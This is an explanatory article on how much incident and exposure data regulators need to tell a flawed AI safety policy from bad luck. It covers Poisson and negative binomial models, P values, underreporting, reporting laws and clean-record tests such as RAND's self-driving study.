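# How much incident data is needed to tell a bad AI policy from bad luck

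## What separates a bad policy from bad luck

A safety policy is the set of rules by which an organisation tests, releases, monitors and withdraws an AI system. Any policy that allows a system to be used leaves some chance of harm, so serious incidents will sometimes happen even under good rules, though more often under bad ones. Anyone judging a policy, whether a regulator, a company's board or a court, therefore has to work out whether there have been more incidents than chance would explain under good rules. This is hard because serious incidents are rare, and small counts vary widely from year to year by chance alone.

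Suppose a company has run an AI system for one year and had 5 serious incidents. At the present level of use, a sound policy would lead to an average of 2 a year, and a flawed policy to 4. A critic can point out that 5 is above even the flawed policy's average. A defender can reply that it is three more than the sound policy's average, and that three extra incidents can be bad luck. Both are right about the numbers, and the question is how strongly 5 incidents in one year suggest that the policy is flawed.

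### Policies, incidents and rates

Safety policies contain several kinds of rules. A release rule sets a condition for putting a system into use. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, the company does not deploy a model that reaches "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks of severe harm. A monitoring rule sets out what staff should do when something looks wrong. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that detect likely breaches of critical security boundaries and page the company's safety, security and research teams. The company expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

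A regulator's permit rule governs who may operate. In California, for example, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses self-driving vehicles. Makers of light vehicles must test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then 50,000 without one before they apply for commercial deployment, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). These makers must also prepare a safety case, a structured demonstration that the hardware, software and operations are safe.

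All three rules are instructions about what to do, but none includes a number of incidents that would show the rule to be inadequate. Anyone judging such a rule by its results has to supply that number, along with some definitions.

An incident is an event that caused harm and meets a definition fixed before counting. That definition determines how much data there will ever be. OpenAI's framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Such events may never happen, and their absence would give almost no information about a policy meant to prevent something that rare. A definition that includes single injuries would give evaluators more incidents to count.

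Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, measured in miles, sessions or tasks. The incident rate is the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure. In the example, the unit is one year at the present level of use. If customers doubled their use, the expected number of incidents under a sound policy would rise to 4 per calendar year, but the rate would stay the same. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that crash counts in automated driving are not estimates of risk until someone defines the exposure behind them. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that raw counts alone cannot show whether a rise reflects more harm per use, more use, or more reporting.

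The tolerable rate is the highest incident rate that whoever judges the policy will accept, stated in advance. Some industries state one. The UK nuclear industry, for example, treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Developers of the most capable AI models mostly rely instead on capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards when a model can do certain things. These thresholds do not specify how likely harm is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company 4% on setting a risk tolerance, partly because the company ruled out "severe harm" without defining it. The review recommended stating a maximum, ideally as a probability and a severity.

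A policy is flawed if its true incident rate is above the tolerable rate, whatever its record so far. In the example, the tolerable rate is 2 incidents a year and the suspected rate is 4, so the rate ratio (the suspected rate divided by the tolerable one) is 2. Real policies could have other rates, such as 2.5 or 7, but the example uses only two to keep the arithmetic simple.

### How often luck alone brings five

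The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when events arrive independently and at a steady average rate. Cutting the year into days shows where it comes from. If a sound policy leads to 2 incidents a year, each day carries a chance of about 2 in 365. The chance of passing through all 365 days without an incident is (1 − 2/365) multiplied by itself 365 times, which is about 13.5%. Cutting the year into hours or minutes hardly changes the answer, which settles at e^(−2), where e is the constant 2.718. The same reasoning for other counts leads to a general formula, in which λ is the expected number of incidents and k is the number that occur:

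P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

Here k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. Setting λ = 2 for the sound policy and λ = 4 for the flawed one gives these probabilities for a single year.

| Incidents in the year | Exactly this many, sound policy | Exactly this many, flawed policy | Likelihood ratio | This many or more, sound policy | This many or more, flawed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 0.14 | 100% | 100% |
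| 1 | 27.1% | 7.3% | 0.27 | 86.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 | 27.1% | 14.7% | 0.54 | 59.4% | 90.8% |
| 3 | 18.0% | 19.5% | 1.08 | 32.3% | 76.2% |
| 4 | 9.0% | 19.5% | 2.17 | 14.3% | 56.7% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 15.6% | 4.33 | 5.3% | 37.1% |
| 6 | 1.2% | 10.4% | 8.66 | 1.7% | 21.5% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 6.0% | 17.3 | 0.5% | 11.1% |

Five or more incidents would occur in about 5% of years under a sound policy and about 37% of years under a flawed one, so this record would be unusual under a sound policy but not typical under a flawed one.

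These figures assume that the incident rate is steady and that incidents are independent, and either assumption can fail. If use grew during the year so that a sound policy would have led to 3 incidents instead of 2, the chance of 5 or more rises from 5% to 18%. If one software defect caused three of the five incidents, the company has had closer to three independent events, and a sound policy leads to three or more in about a third of all years. However, incidents falling close together are weak evidence of a shared cause. Five incidents scattered at random over twelve equal months fall in five different months only 38% of the time, so at least two will usually share a month by chance.

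Real incident records can look roughly Poisson. Abraham and colleagues analysed 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles over 128 months, using a public database that relies on media reports. They found that 57% of the months had no incidents, while a Poisson distribution with the same average predicts about 56%. This comparison is a loose check because it tests only one feature of the record. The researchers also found cycles of crisis and recovery, which do not fit a constant rate.

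### What the five incidents are evidence of

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the record is under a flawed policy than under a sound one. For exactly 5 incidents it is 15.6% divided by 3.6%, or about 4.3. In this example the formula reduces to 2^k × e^(−2), where k is the number of incidents. Each incident doubles the ratio, because the flawed policy's rate is twice the sound one's. The year of use multiplies the ratio by e^(−2), or 0.135, because a flawed policy would be expected to produce more incidents in that time. The two effects nearly cancel at 3 incidents, so that record is almost no help in telling the policies apart. A year without incidents would be about 7 times more probable under a sound policy than under a flawed one.

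Dividing the 37% by the 5% instead gives a ratio of 7, which overstates the critic's case because both percentages include the chance of 6, 7 or 8 incidents in a year, which did not happen.

The 5% is a P value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the tested hypothesis and every other assumption of the model were true. The hypothesis here is that the rate is no higher than 2 a year. Many people misread a P value as the probability that the hypothesis is true, and would conclude that the company's policy has only a 5% chance of being sound. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) put this error first in their list of 25 misinterpretations in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, and *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* still counts it among the severe and widespread ones.

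The probability that a company with a bad record has a flawed policy depends on how common flawed policies are. Suppose every company in an industry has a sound policy. About one in nineteen, or 5%, will still record 5 or more incidents in a year, and none of those companies will have a flawed policy. If every company instead had a flawed policy, all the companies with 5 or more incidents would have one. The 5% is the same in both cases because it describes only how often a sound policy leads to that many incidents. Calculating the probability that a policy is flawed therefore also requires a prior, which is a judgment of how probable a flaw was before the record came in.

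Statisticians disagree about how the two measures relate. A P value of 5% seems to imply odds of nineteen to one against the policy, but the likelihood ratio is only 4.3. Greenland and colleagues report that some statisticians conclude from such comparisons that P values overstate the evidence. Others do not accept likelihood ratios as the standard, and value P values for the information they give about the error rates of decisions. The disagreement matters less for the company's case than it may seem, as long as everyone uses the likelihood ratio to judge how far this record should move an opinion, and error rates to judge how a rule for reaching verdicts would perform over many companies and years.

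### False alarms, misses and power

Suppose that a regulator calls a policy flawed if a year brings 5 or more incidents. If the policy is sound, the regulator would wrongly call it flawed, a false alarm, in 5.3% of years. If the policy is flawed, the regulator would miss it in 63% of years. The test's power, which is the probability that it detects a flawed policy of a stated rate ratio, is the remaining 37%.

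Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At 4 incidents, power rises to 57%, but 14% of sound policies set off a false alarm. A regulator who keeps to the usual false-alarm limit of 5% has to wait for 6 incidents, because a threshold of 5 gives a rate of 5.3%. Power then drops to about 21%. With one year of data at this level of use, no threshold keeps both error rates low.

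The company's record is 4.3 times more probable under a flawed policy than under a sound one, but by the same convention its P value of 0.053 is "not statistically significant". A press office could therefore announce that the regulator had found no evidence of a problem. Greenland and colleagues warn against inferring that the tested hypothesis is true because a result is above the cut-off. The test has a power of only 21%, so a flawed policy would usually produce a non-significant result too.

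These error rates describe how the rule performs over many uses, not whether any single verdict is right. If the regulator calls a sound policy flawed, the regulator is wrong, and the rule's low error rate does not help the company.

### Three claims that people confuse

After a bad year, people argue about the outcome, the incident rate and the decision, often in the same sentence. The claim that the outcome was bad needs no statistics, because five serious incidents happened and people were harmed. The claim that the incident rate is too high is about how many incidents the policy would lead to over many years of the same use, and the calculations above address only this claim. The claim that the decision was unreasonable is about what the company knew, or should have known, when it adopted the policy.

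A policy can be flawed, a year can go badly, and a decision can be unreasonable, each without the others. A sound policy that averages 2 incidents a year will still have a year of 5 or more about once in nineteen years. A flawed one that averages 4 will have 2 or fewer in about 24% of years, and those years look tolerable. If careful tests before release gave the company good grounds to expect 2 incidents a year and the true rate turned out to be 4, the policy is flawed but adopting it was reasonable. A company that skipped the tests and happened to end up with a rate of 2 made an unreasonable decision, even though its policy is sound.

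The outcome, the rate and the decision each require different evidence. An accident investigation can establish the outcome. Estimating the rate requires a count of incidents and a measure of exposure. Judging the decision requires documents, such as test results, warnings from staff and records of the options the company turned down. A count of later incidents is weak evidence about that decision, though it is tempting to judge decisions by their outcomes. The count does matter for judging the next decision, because a company that keeps the policy after the fifth incident is making a new choice with knowledge of all five.

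Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires regular risk reports. When the company puts certain models to internal use between reports, the next report must discuss how it made that decision and whether the decision appears reasonable in light of noteworthy new information. Readers should judge how the decision was made separately from how it looks now, since a decision can look wrong today because of facts that nobody had at the time.

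### What to fix before looking at the record

Much of the disagreement over a sparse record is about choices that people made after seeing it. Greenland and colleagues note that the cut-off for a test is part of its design and should not change in light of the data. The same applies to everything else that feeds into the calculation, including which incidents count as serious. One borderline case can decide the result, and someone who classifies it after seeing the record already knows which way it will push. If the company persuades the regulator that one of the five incidents was not serious, the chance of a record this bad under a sound policy rises from 5% to 14%. If a critic finds a sixth serious incident that the company had classed as minor, the chance falls to under 2%.

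Whoever judges a policy first has to define an incident in enough detail that two impartial people would classify the same events the same way. They should then choose a unit of exposure that tracks the opportunities for harm, such as miles for a vehicle or perhaps tasks for a software agent. Finally, they have to state the tolerable rate in that unit and the smallest proportional increase over that rate worth detecting. A regulator who would act only if the rate doubled needs far less data than one who cares about a 10% rise.

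Finally, the judge has to decide how often they are willing to call a sound policy flawed, and how often to miss a flawed one. These rates should be chosen for the system in question rather than set at 5% by convention, because which error is worse depends on the system. A false alarm may take a useful system away from its customers, while a miss leaves people exposed to harm for as long as the policy stays in force.

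## Counting incidents and exposure

Once a judge has fixed the definition, the unit of exposure and the tolerable rate, someone has to fill in the actual numbers. These usually come from reports, such as crash forms, news stories, complaints and lawsuits, and reports are not yet a rate. The number of distinct incidents on record is roughly the true incident rate, multiplied by the exposure, multiplied by the share of incidents that anyone reports. To recover the rate, the judge has to divide:

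incident rate = distinct incidents on record / (exposure × share reported)

A record that grows only because use or reporting has grown is no evidence that the policy is flawed.

### From reports to a rate

The definition of an incident has to stay the same for the whole record. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires certain companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but it narrowed the rules from June 16, 2025. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), companies no longer have to report a minor crash in which another vehicle hit theirs and the damage is unlikely to exceed $1,000. Suppose a fleet has 100 crashes a year, 30 of them of this kind. Its reported crashes would drop from 100 to 70 even if its vehicles drove no differently. Applying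 the narrower definition to the years before and after the change makes the counts comparable.

Outside transport, incidents often have no common definition. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus on what counts as an AI incident. The AI Incident Database, the media-based source of the 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents described earlier, includes cases in which an AI system nearly caused harm. Abraham and colleagues rated 33 of those 75 incidents as negligible, 39 as minor and 3 as substantial. One of the three substantial cases was a set of allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software, not a crash. The same record therefore contains 75 incidents if every case counts, 3 if only substantial cases count, and 2 if the Tesla allegations are also excluded.

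The next step is to remove duplicates. Those 75 incidents had generated 565 media reports, so a count of reports would be 7.5 times too high. The error is also uneven, because a fatal crash gets far more coverage than a scrape. Official records contain duplicates too. Earlier versions of the US order required several companies to report the same crash, but the current one requires a second report only from a company with different information. When a company files several versions of a report, NHTSA uses the latest. Matching names helps find possible duplicates, but someone has to read the entries to confirm them. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, searched a database of 415 AI lawsuits for entries with the same plaintiff and defendant, then compared the jurisdictions and facts. They found four pairs in which both entries described the same dispute,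 which left 411 cases.

Each incident should then be dated by when it happened. For the autonomous-vehicle incidents, reports came 170 days after the event on average, so a count by report date puts many incidents in the wrong quarter. Using report dates can even reverse a trend. The series that Abraham and colleagues studied declined over time when counted by report date, but it rose by about 44% every 37 months in one of their models when they used the date of occurrence. A straight-line fit to the occurrence dates showed no clear trend.

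When incidents are dated by when they occurred, recent months look quiet because many of their reports haven't arrived yet. The usual correction, called nowcasting, divides the count so far by the share of reports that normally arrive in that time. If a fifth of a month's incidents are usually reported by the end of the month, and 2 have been reported, the estimate is 10. One more report would raise it to 15, so anyone judging a policy from a sparse record should probably leave out the last few months.

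Exposure is the hardest number to find for most AI systems. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, lists three possible units of exposure for medical AI: each model output, each decision a clinician makes with AI advice, and each patient encounter in which an AI system is active. Suppose a hospital records 6 harmful events in a year with 3,000 encounters of this kind, 12,000 AI-assisted decisions and 600,000 model outputs. Its rate is 2 per 1,000 encounters, 0.5 per 1,000 decisions or 1 per 100,000 outputs. All three rates are correct, but they can change by different amounts. If a software update doubles the number of background outputs per patient, the rate per output halves even if the same number of patients are harmed. The AI-assisted decision is probably the best unit because it is where the AI can affect care, but Santoro notes that most electronic health records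 do not log it.

The exposure also has to match the incidents in place and time. Abraham and colleagues divided 39 incidents by 23.4 million autonomous miles to get a rate of 1.67 per million miles. The companies drove all of those miles in California, but some of the incidents happened elsewhere, which raises the rate. The researchers advise caution in comparing it with rates for human drivers.

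### How much goes unreported

Suppose a system causes 100 incidents in each of two years, with the same exposure. If people report 30% of them in the first year and 60% in the second, the record shows 30 incidents and then 60. The incident rate appears to double even though the system has not changed. That apparent increase is as large as the difference between a sound policy and a flawed one in the example of the company with 5 incidents.

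Underreporting does less damage when the share of incidents reported is steady, even if it is low. If each incident has the same chance q of reaching the record, independently of the others, the recorded incidents still follow a Poisson distribution, with q times the true average. The judge then needs 1/q times as much exposure to collect the same number of incidents, or 3.3 times as much at 30% and 1.7 times at 60%. If half of all incidents went unreported, the company's record would average 1 incident a year under a sound policy and 2 under a flawed one, so two years of use would provide as much evidence as one year with full reporting.

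Not knowing what share of incidents is reported is worse, because more exposure does not help. A policy that leads to 2 incidents a year with 60% reporting produces an average of 1.2 reports a year, and so does a policy that leads to 4 incidents a year with 30% reporting. If the judge knows only that the share is between 30% and 60%, they cannot tell the two policies apart from the number of reports, however many years of data they have.

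One way to estimate the share of incidents that get recorded is to compare two lists that different people compiled. Suppose a regulator's list has 40 incidents, a hospital's list has 30, and 12 appear on both. The regulator recorded 12 of the hospital's 30, or 40%. If that share holds for incidents in general, the regulator's 40 are 40% of a total of about 100. The two lists together contain 58 incidents, so about 42 are on neither. This method, known as capture–recapture, assumes that appearing on one list does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. But serious incidents tend to appear on both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

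Some industries know roughly what share of incidents go unreported. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that US aviation's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most of those reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute, and air traffic staff supply 7% of the total. Nothing comparable exists for general-purpose AI. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, describes such reporting systems as passive surveillance because the authority waits for others to come forward. Whether they do depends on their incentives, including the fear of blame. The paper also warns that broad or vague reporting duties can discourage people from taking part or overwhelm the system with poor data.

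Counting only events that are hard to hide, such as deaths and hospital admissions, makes the share that gets reported higher and steadier. It also leaves fewer events to count, so anyone judging a policy has to weigh more reliable reporting against a larger count.

### A news database against mandatory reports

Abraham and colleagues had a rare chance to check the AI Incident Database, which is based on media reports, against an official record. California requires companies that test self-driving vehicles on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their autonomous miles every year, and penalizes those that don't. The researchers compared the monthly number of collisions in these reports with the number of autonomous-vehicle incidents in the database. They say the two records overlap for 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span only 74.

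The database had between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the official record had up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Shifting the database by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation only to 0.199, and no shift of up to six months made it statistically significant.

The researchers then used the level and trend of each series to sort its months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sets of labels agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062.

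Both results make the database look somewhat worse than it is. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while the official record had at least one collision in every month, so the labels for those 46 months could not agree. The correlation was also bound to be low, because the database averaged only about 0.6 incidents a month and most of its variation is therefore chance. Its reported mean and variance imply that the correlation would be only about 0.4 even if the underlying rates were perfectly correlated. The two sources also cover different events, since the database includes incidents outside California and incidents involving driver-assistance systems that a human supervises.

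The robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its vehicles dragged a pedestrian. In the official record, Cruise's collisions then fell from between 6 and 8 a month to almost none. In the media-based database, incidents rose over the following six months, though not by a statistically significant amount, and the researchers attribute the rise to press coverage. Someone with only that database might have concluded that taking the vehicles off the road had made things worse. A media-based database can show what sorts of harm occur, but it is a poor basis for judging whether a policy's incident rate has changed.

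### Rising counts and faster-rising use

The most widely quoted figures on AI incidents come from the same database. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026), citing Stanford's annual AI Index, reports that it recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of about 55% a year. These counts are compatible with a steady, falling or rising incident rate, depending on how fast the use of AI grew. Assuming people reported the same share of incidents each year, the rate did not change if use also grew by 55% a year. It fell by 39% over the two years if use doubled each year, and rose by 143% if use stayed flat.

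The counts also do not measure the total amount of harm. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the AI Incident Database's human editors work slowly and that its coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. Totals for past years also change as the editors add older incidents. A monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, collects incidents automatically from news in many languages. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the database had for all of 2025.

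Trout and colleagues tried to supply the missing measure of usage for generative and other frontier AI. They built an incident index from four sources: incidents in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and by Anthropic about content and accounts they had acted on. Their usage index combined user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, messages sent to ChatGPT, the volume of text that models process, and companies' spending on AI models, which they counted twice. They set each series to 1 in 2023 where they had data for that year, then averaged the series within each index.

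By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. The researchers repeated the calculation leaving out each source and each pair of sources in turn, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception counted incidents only from the companies' disclosures, which have little data for 2023.

This is decent evidence that use has grown faster than recorded incidents, but much weaker evidence that AI has become safer per use. The incident index mixes harms that happened with attempts that the companies blocked, and a company that spends more on detection will find more of both. There are only three yearly figures, and the researchers call the index a very noisy signal. They also suspect that under-reporting has grown as AI incidents have become less newsworthy. If the share of incidents reported had fallen to a fifth of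 its 2023 level, that alone would explain the whole decline.

The size of the drop also depends heavily on which series are compared. Database incidents per dollar of business spending on AI models fell by 91% in two years. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports per ChatGPT message, the only comparison within a single company, fell by 12.5% in one year. An industry-wide average cannot show whether any one company's policy is flawed, because that company's rate could easily rise while the average falls.

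### When one defect causes several incidents

The Poisson model assumes that incidents occur independently, which is doubtful for software because every copy of a system can share the same defect. Suppose each defect causes exactly 3 incidents before the company fixes it. If defects arrive independently at an average of c a year, the yearly number of defects has a mean of c and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of c. The number of incidents is three times the number of defects, so its mean is 3c and its variance is 9c. The variance is then three times the mean, whereas the Poisson model requires them to be equal.

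Clustering makes bad years more common under a sound policy. If incidents are independent and average 2 a year, 6 or more occur in 1.7% of years. If each defect instead causes three incidents, the same average means two-thirds of a defect a year. Six or more incidents then require at least two defects, which happens in 14% of years.

To check for clustering, the judge divides the record into periods, works out how many incidents to expect in each from its exposure, and calculates the dispersion:

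dispersion = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected, divided by (number of periods − number of fitted parameters)

A value near 1 fits a Poisson record, and a value well above 1 suggests clustering or some other change that the expected numbers leave out. Suppose twelve months of equal exposure have 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 5, 0 and 2 incidents. The total is 12, so the expected number is 1 a month. The squared differences add up to 34, and dividing by 11 (twelve periods minus one fitted average) gives 3.1. Independent incidents would produce a value this high in well under 1% of records.

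The simplest correction is to divide the number of incidents by the dispersion, 3.1. The 12 incidents then provide about as much information as 4 independent ones, and the judge needs about three times as many incidents for the same precision. If the number of incidents stays the same, the margin of error widens by a factor of about 1.8, the square root of 3.1.

A fuller correction replaces the Poisson distribution with the negative binomial, whose variance is the mean plus α times the mean squared. A larger α means stronger clustering. With α at 0.5, the chance of 5 or more incidents in a year if the company's policy is sound rises from 5.3% to 10.9%, and the likelihood ratio for exactly 5 incidents drops from 4.3 to 1.9. Moderate clustering would therefore remove most of the evidence against the policy that the bad year seemed to provide.

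Abraham and colleagues went through these steps with deepfake incidents, where a single viral case can set off a wave of reports. Their sum of 185.2, divided by 99, gave a dispersion of 1.87 (the paper prints 1.85), so they switched to the negative binomial. They set α at 1.5 to keep enough variation for a later step, although 0.5 fitted the data better. The remaining dispersion was 0.48, which means they had overcorrected.

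Careless counting can also make incidents look clustered when they are not. In the same research, the variance of the uncorrected series was 12 to 14 times the mean. Dating the autonomous-vehicle incidents by when they occurred reduced it to 1.2 times the mean. Analysts therefore need to remove duplicates and correct dates before calculating the dispersion.

With only five incidents, the check has almost no power to find clustering. A judge can instead use a dispersion figure from a larger record of similar but milder events, or look for shared causes by grouping incidents by software version and by what went wrong. Confidentiality makes this grouping harder in the US. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) objects that companies may withhold as confidential the version of the automation software, the description of the crash, and whether the vehicle was operating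 within the conditions it was designed for.

A count that groups incidents by cause should still record the repeats. If one defect caused three crashes, the release rule failed once. But the second and third crashes happened after the company could have learned of the first, so they are evidence about its monitoring rule.

### Which laws supply which numbers

Federal crash reporting in the US records incidents but not the miles driven, the exposure needed to calculate a crash rate. NHTSA's order, which the agency describes as an early-warning mechanism, requires named companies to report certain crashes within five days of learning of them. The rule applies if an automated driving or driver-assistance system was in use and someone died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, or the crash involved a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. For self-driving vehicles, it also covers crashes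 after which a vehicle needs towing, and reports of less serious crashes are due monthly. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* notes that early reports can be incomplete or unverified.

This duty depends on an approval that needs periodic renewal, because under US law nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid approval number. The White House's Office of Management and Budget approved the data collection for three years in March 2023, and in May 2026 NHTSA applied to reinstate that approval for another three. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a regulation.

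California's rules for self-driving vehicles are the exception because they require reports of both collisions and annual mileage. But the mileage reports historically left out driving outside the state and on private roads, and the state has had different reporting rules for testing and for commercial deployment. California has since changed its reporting requirements, so comparing data from before and after the change requires the same care as with any other change of definition.

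SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models, has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but doesn't require them to report how much people use the models. SB 53 and the EU AI Act both set high thresholds for reporting, and Williams and Scurrell argue that such thresholds contribute to severe undercounting.

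The EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents but, again, not a matching measure of exposure. Its obligations for general-purpose models took effect in 2025. In April 2026, Santoro gave August 2026 as the start of the act's incident-reporting provisions. That date is less certain for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, because the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone their rules. Anyone relying on the reports will need to check which systems the duty covers at the time.

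For general-purpose AI, the best exposure figures are in the companies' own logs of sessions, messages and tasks. To calculate an incident rate, a regulator will have to ask for those figures along with the incident reports, both covering the same period, product and countries.

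## How many incidents a one-time test needs

With a count of incidents and a matching measure of exposure, a regulator can test a policy against its tolerable incident rate. The simplest test is done once. The regulator decides in advance how long the record will be and how many incidents will count against the policy, then counts the incidents when the record is complete. A regulator who instead checks every month and stops when the count looks bad will raise false alarms more often than the stated rate, and needs the sequential tests in the next section.

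The number of incidents needed depends mainly on the rate ratio. To detect a policy with twice the tolerable rate, the record must be long enough that a sound policy would average about 9 incidents, and the regulator should call the policy flawed at 15 or more. To detect a policy with three times the tolerable rate, the record only has to be long enough for an average of 3, and the threshold is 7. For the company with a tolerable rate of 2 incidents a year, the first record would take 4.5 years and the second 1.5 years.

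### What a clean record rules out

Many safety claims rest on a record with no incidents. If a policy averages m incidents over some period, then under the Poisson formula the chance of having none is e^(−m). That chance falls to 5% when m is ln 20, or about 3. A clean record therefore rules out an incident rate at 95% confidence only if a policy with that rate would have averaged at least about 3 incidents in the same period. In the company's case, 18 months without an incident rule out a rate of 2 a year or more, and 9 months rule out 4 a year or more. As with a P value, the 95% is not the probability that the true rate is below that limit.

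Doctors use the same rule for complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported no deaths in their operations. If none of n patients has had a complication, the upper 95% limit on its risk is 3/n, as long as n is above 30. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* (2013) gives the example of a hospital that starts putting low-risk heart patients in ordinary beds without monitors. If nothing has gone wrong after six months and 100 patients, the true risk could still be as high as 3%.

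Drug regulators accept similar gaps. *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), generally recommends testing a drug on 1,500 people if patients will take it long-term for a condition that isn't life-threatening. If none of the 1,500 has a particular side effect, its risk could still be 1 in 500. Only 100 of them need to take the drug for a full year, so an effect that takes a year to appear could harm 3% of patients without showing up in testing. The FDA expects some risks to emerge only after approval, when many thousands of people use the drug.

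The upper limit is not an estimate of the risk. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that classifying side effects by this limit can make some look more common than they are. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, add that such caution can lead to worse decisions later, and recommend using prior knowledge openly instead.

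The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed an incident. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a report of no harm from a treatment to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If only half of the company's incidents are recorded, the test needs three years of data instead of 18 months. Clustering also lengthens the time needed. If each defect causes three incidents, a policy with a rate of 2 incidents a year takes four and a half years to reach an average of 3 defects.

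Even a good policy will often fail a clean-record test. To have an 80% chance of getting through the 18 months without an incident, the company would need a true rate about one-thirteenth of the tolerable one, or one incident in nearly seven years. A regulator can make a good policy more likely to pass by allowing some incidents and requiring a longer record. With no incidents allowed, the record must be long enough to average 3 incidents at the tolerable rate. That average rises to 4.7 if one incident is allowed, 6.3 if two are, and 10.5 if five are, which would take the company more than five years. The regulator has to choose the allowance before the test starts.

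### The RAND study of self-driving cars

The best-known use of the clean-record rule is in *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's April 2016 RAND Corporation report on how far self-driving cars would have to drive before anyone could conclude they were as safe as human drivers. The benchmark was the 2013 US traffic death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the required distance, 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

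At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles, over which human drivers would average 0.014 deaths, so the absence of deaths was almost no evidence of how deadly the cars were. Commercial fleets have since driven much farther, and a later section examines their records. A few months before the report, Kalra had pointed out in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) that 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in only six weeks. But during those weeks the public would be sharing the road with 10,000 unproven cars.

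The figure of 275 million miles applies only if nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also considered cars that cause 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. Demonstrating that difference at 95% confidence would take about 5 billion miles with 50% power, or about 11 billion with 80% power. The 100 cars would need 518 years to drive the larger distance. Over that distance they would cause about 99 deaths, compared with 124 for human drivers. If the cars were only 5% safer, the distance needed would rise to 215 billion miles.

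Less severe events are more common, so a fleet collects enough of them sooner. Showing a 20% improvement with 80% power takes 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. The test still needs about 99 events in each case.

Anyone quoting the study should state the test's power. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, gives the study's result for a 20% improvement as 5 billion miles, which is correct only for a test that would miss the improvement half the time. A third figure in the study, 8.8 billion miles, is the distance needed to estimate the death rate to within 20%, not to compare it with the human rate.

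The journal version, *Driving to safety* (2016), has the same figures but adds that developers will probably improve the cars during a test that lasts for years, so even more miles may be necessary. Phil Koopman, who writes on the safety of automated vehicles, made a stronger version of this objection on a mailing list. He argued that every software update and every change in the conditions where the cars drive potentially invalidates earlier experience (Koopman 2025, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*).

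This is a serious problem for someone judging a particular version of the software. It is less serious for someone judging a safety policy, because the same rules for testing, release and monitoring can cover many versions. Incidents from all those versions count towards the policy's rate as long as the rules stay the same. But that rate is an average and may not describe the version now in use.

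### How long a record has to be to detect a flaw

The test needs enough exposure that a sound policy triggers a false alarm no more than 5% of the time and a flawed policy triggers an alarm at least 80% of the time. Let m be the average number of incidents over the whole record under a policy with exactly the tolerable rate. A flawed policy with R times that rate averages R × m incidents.

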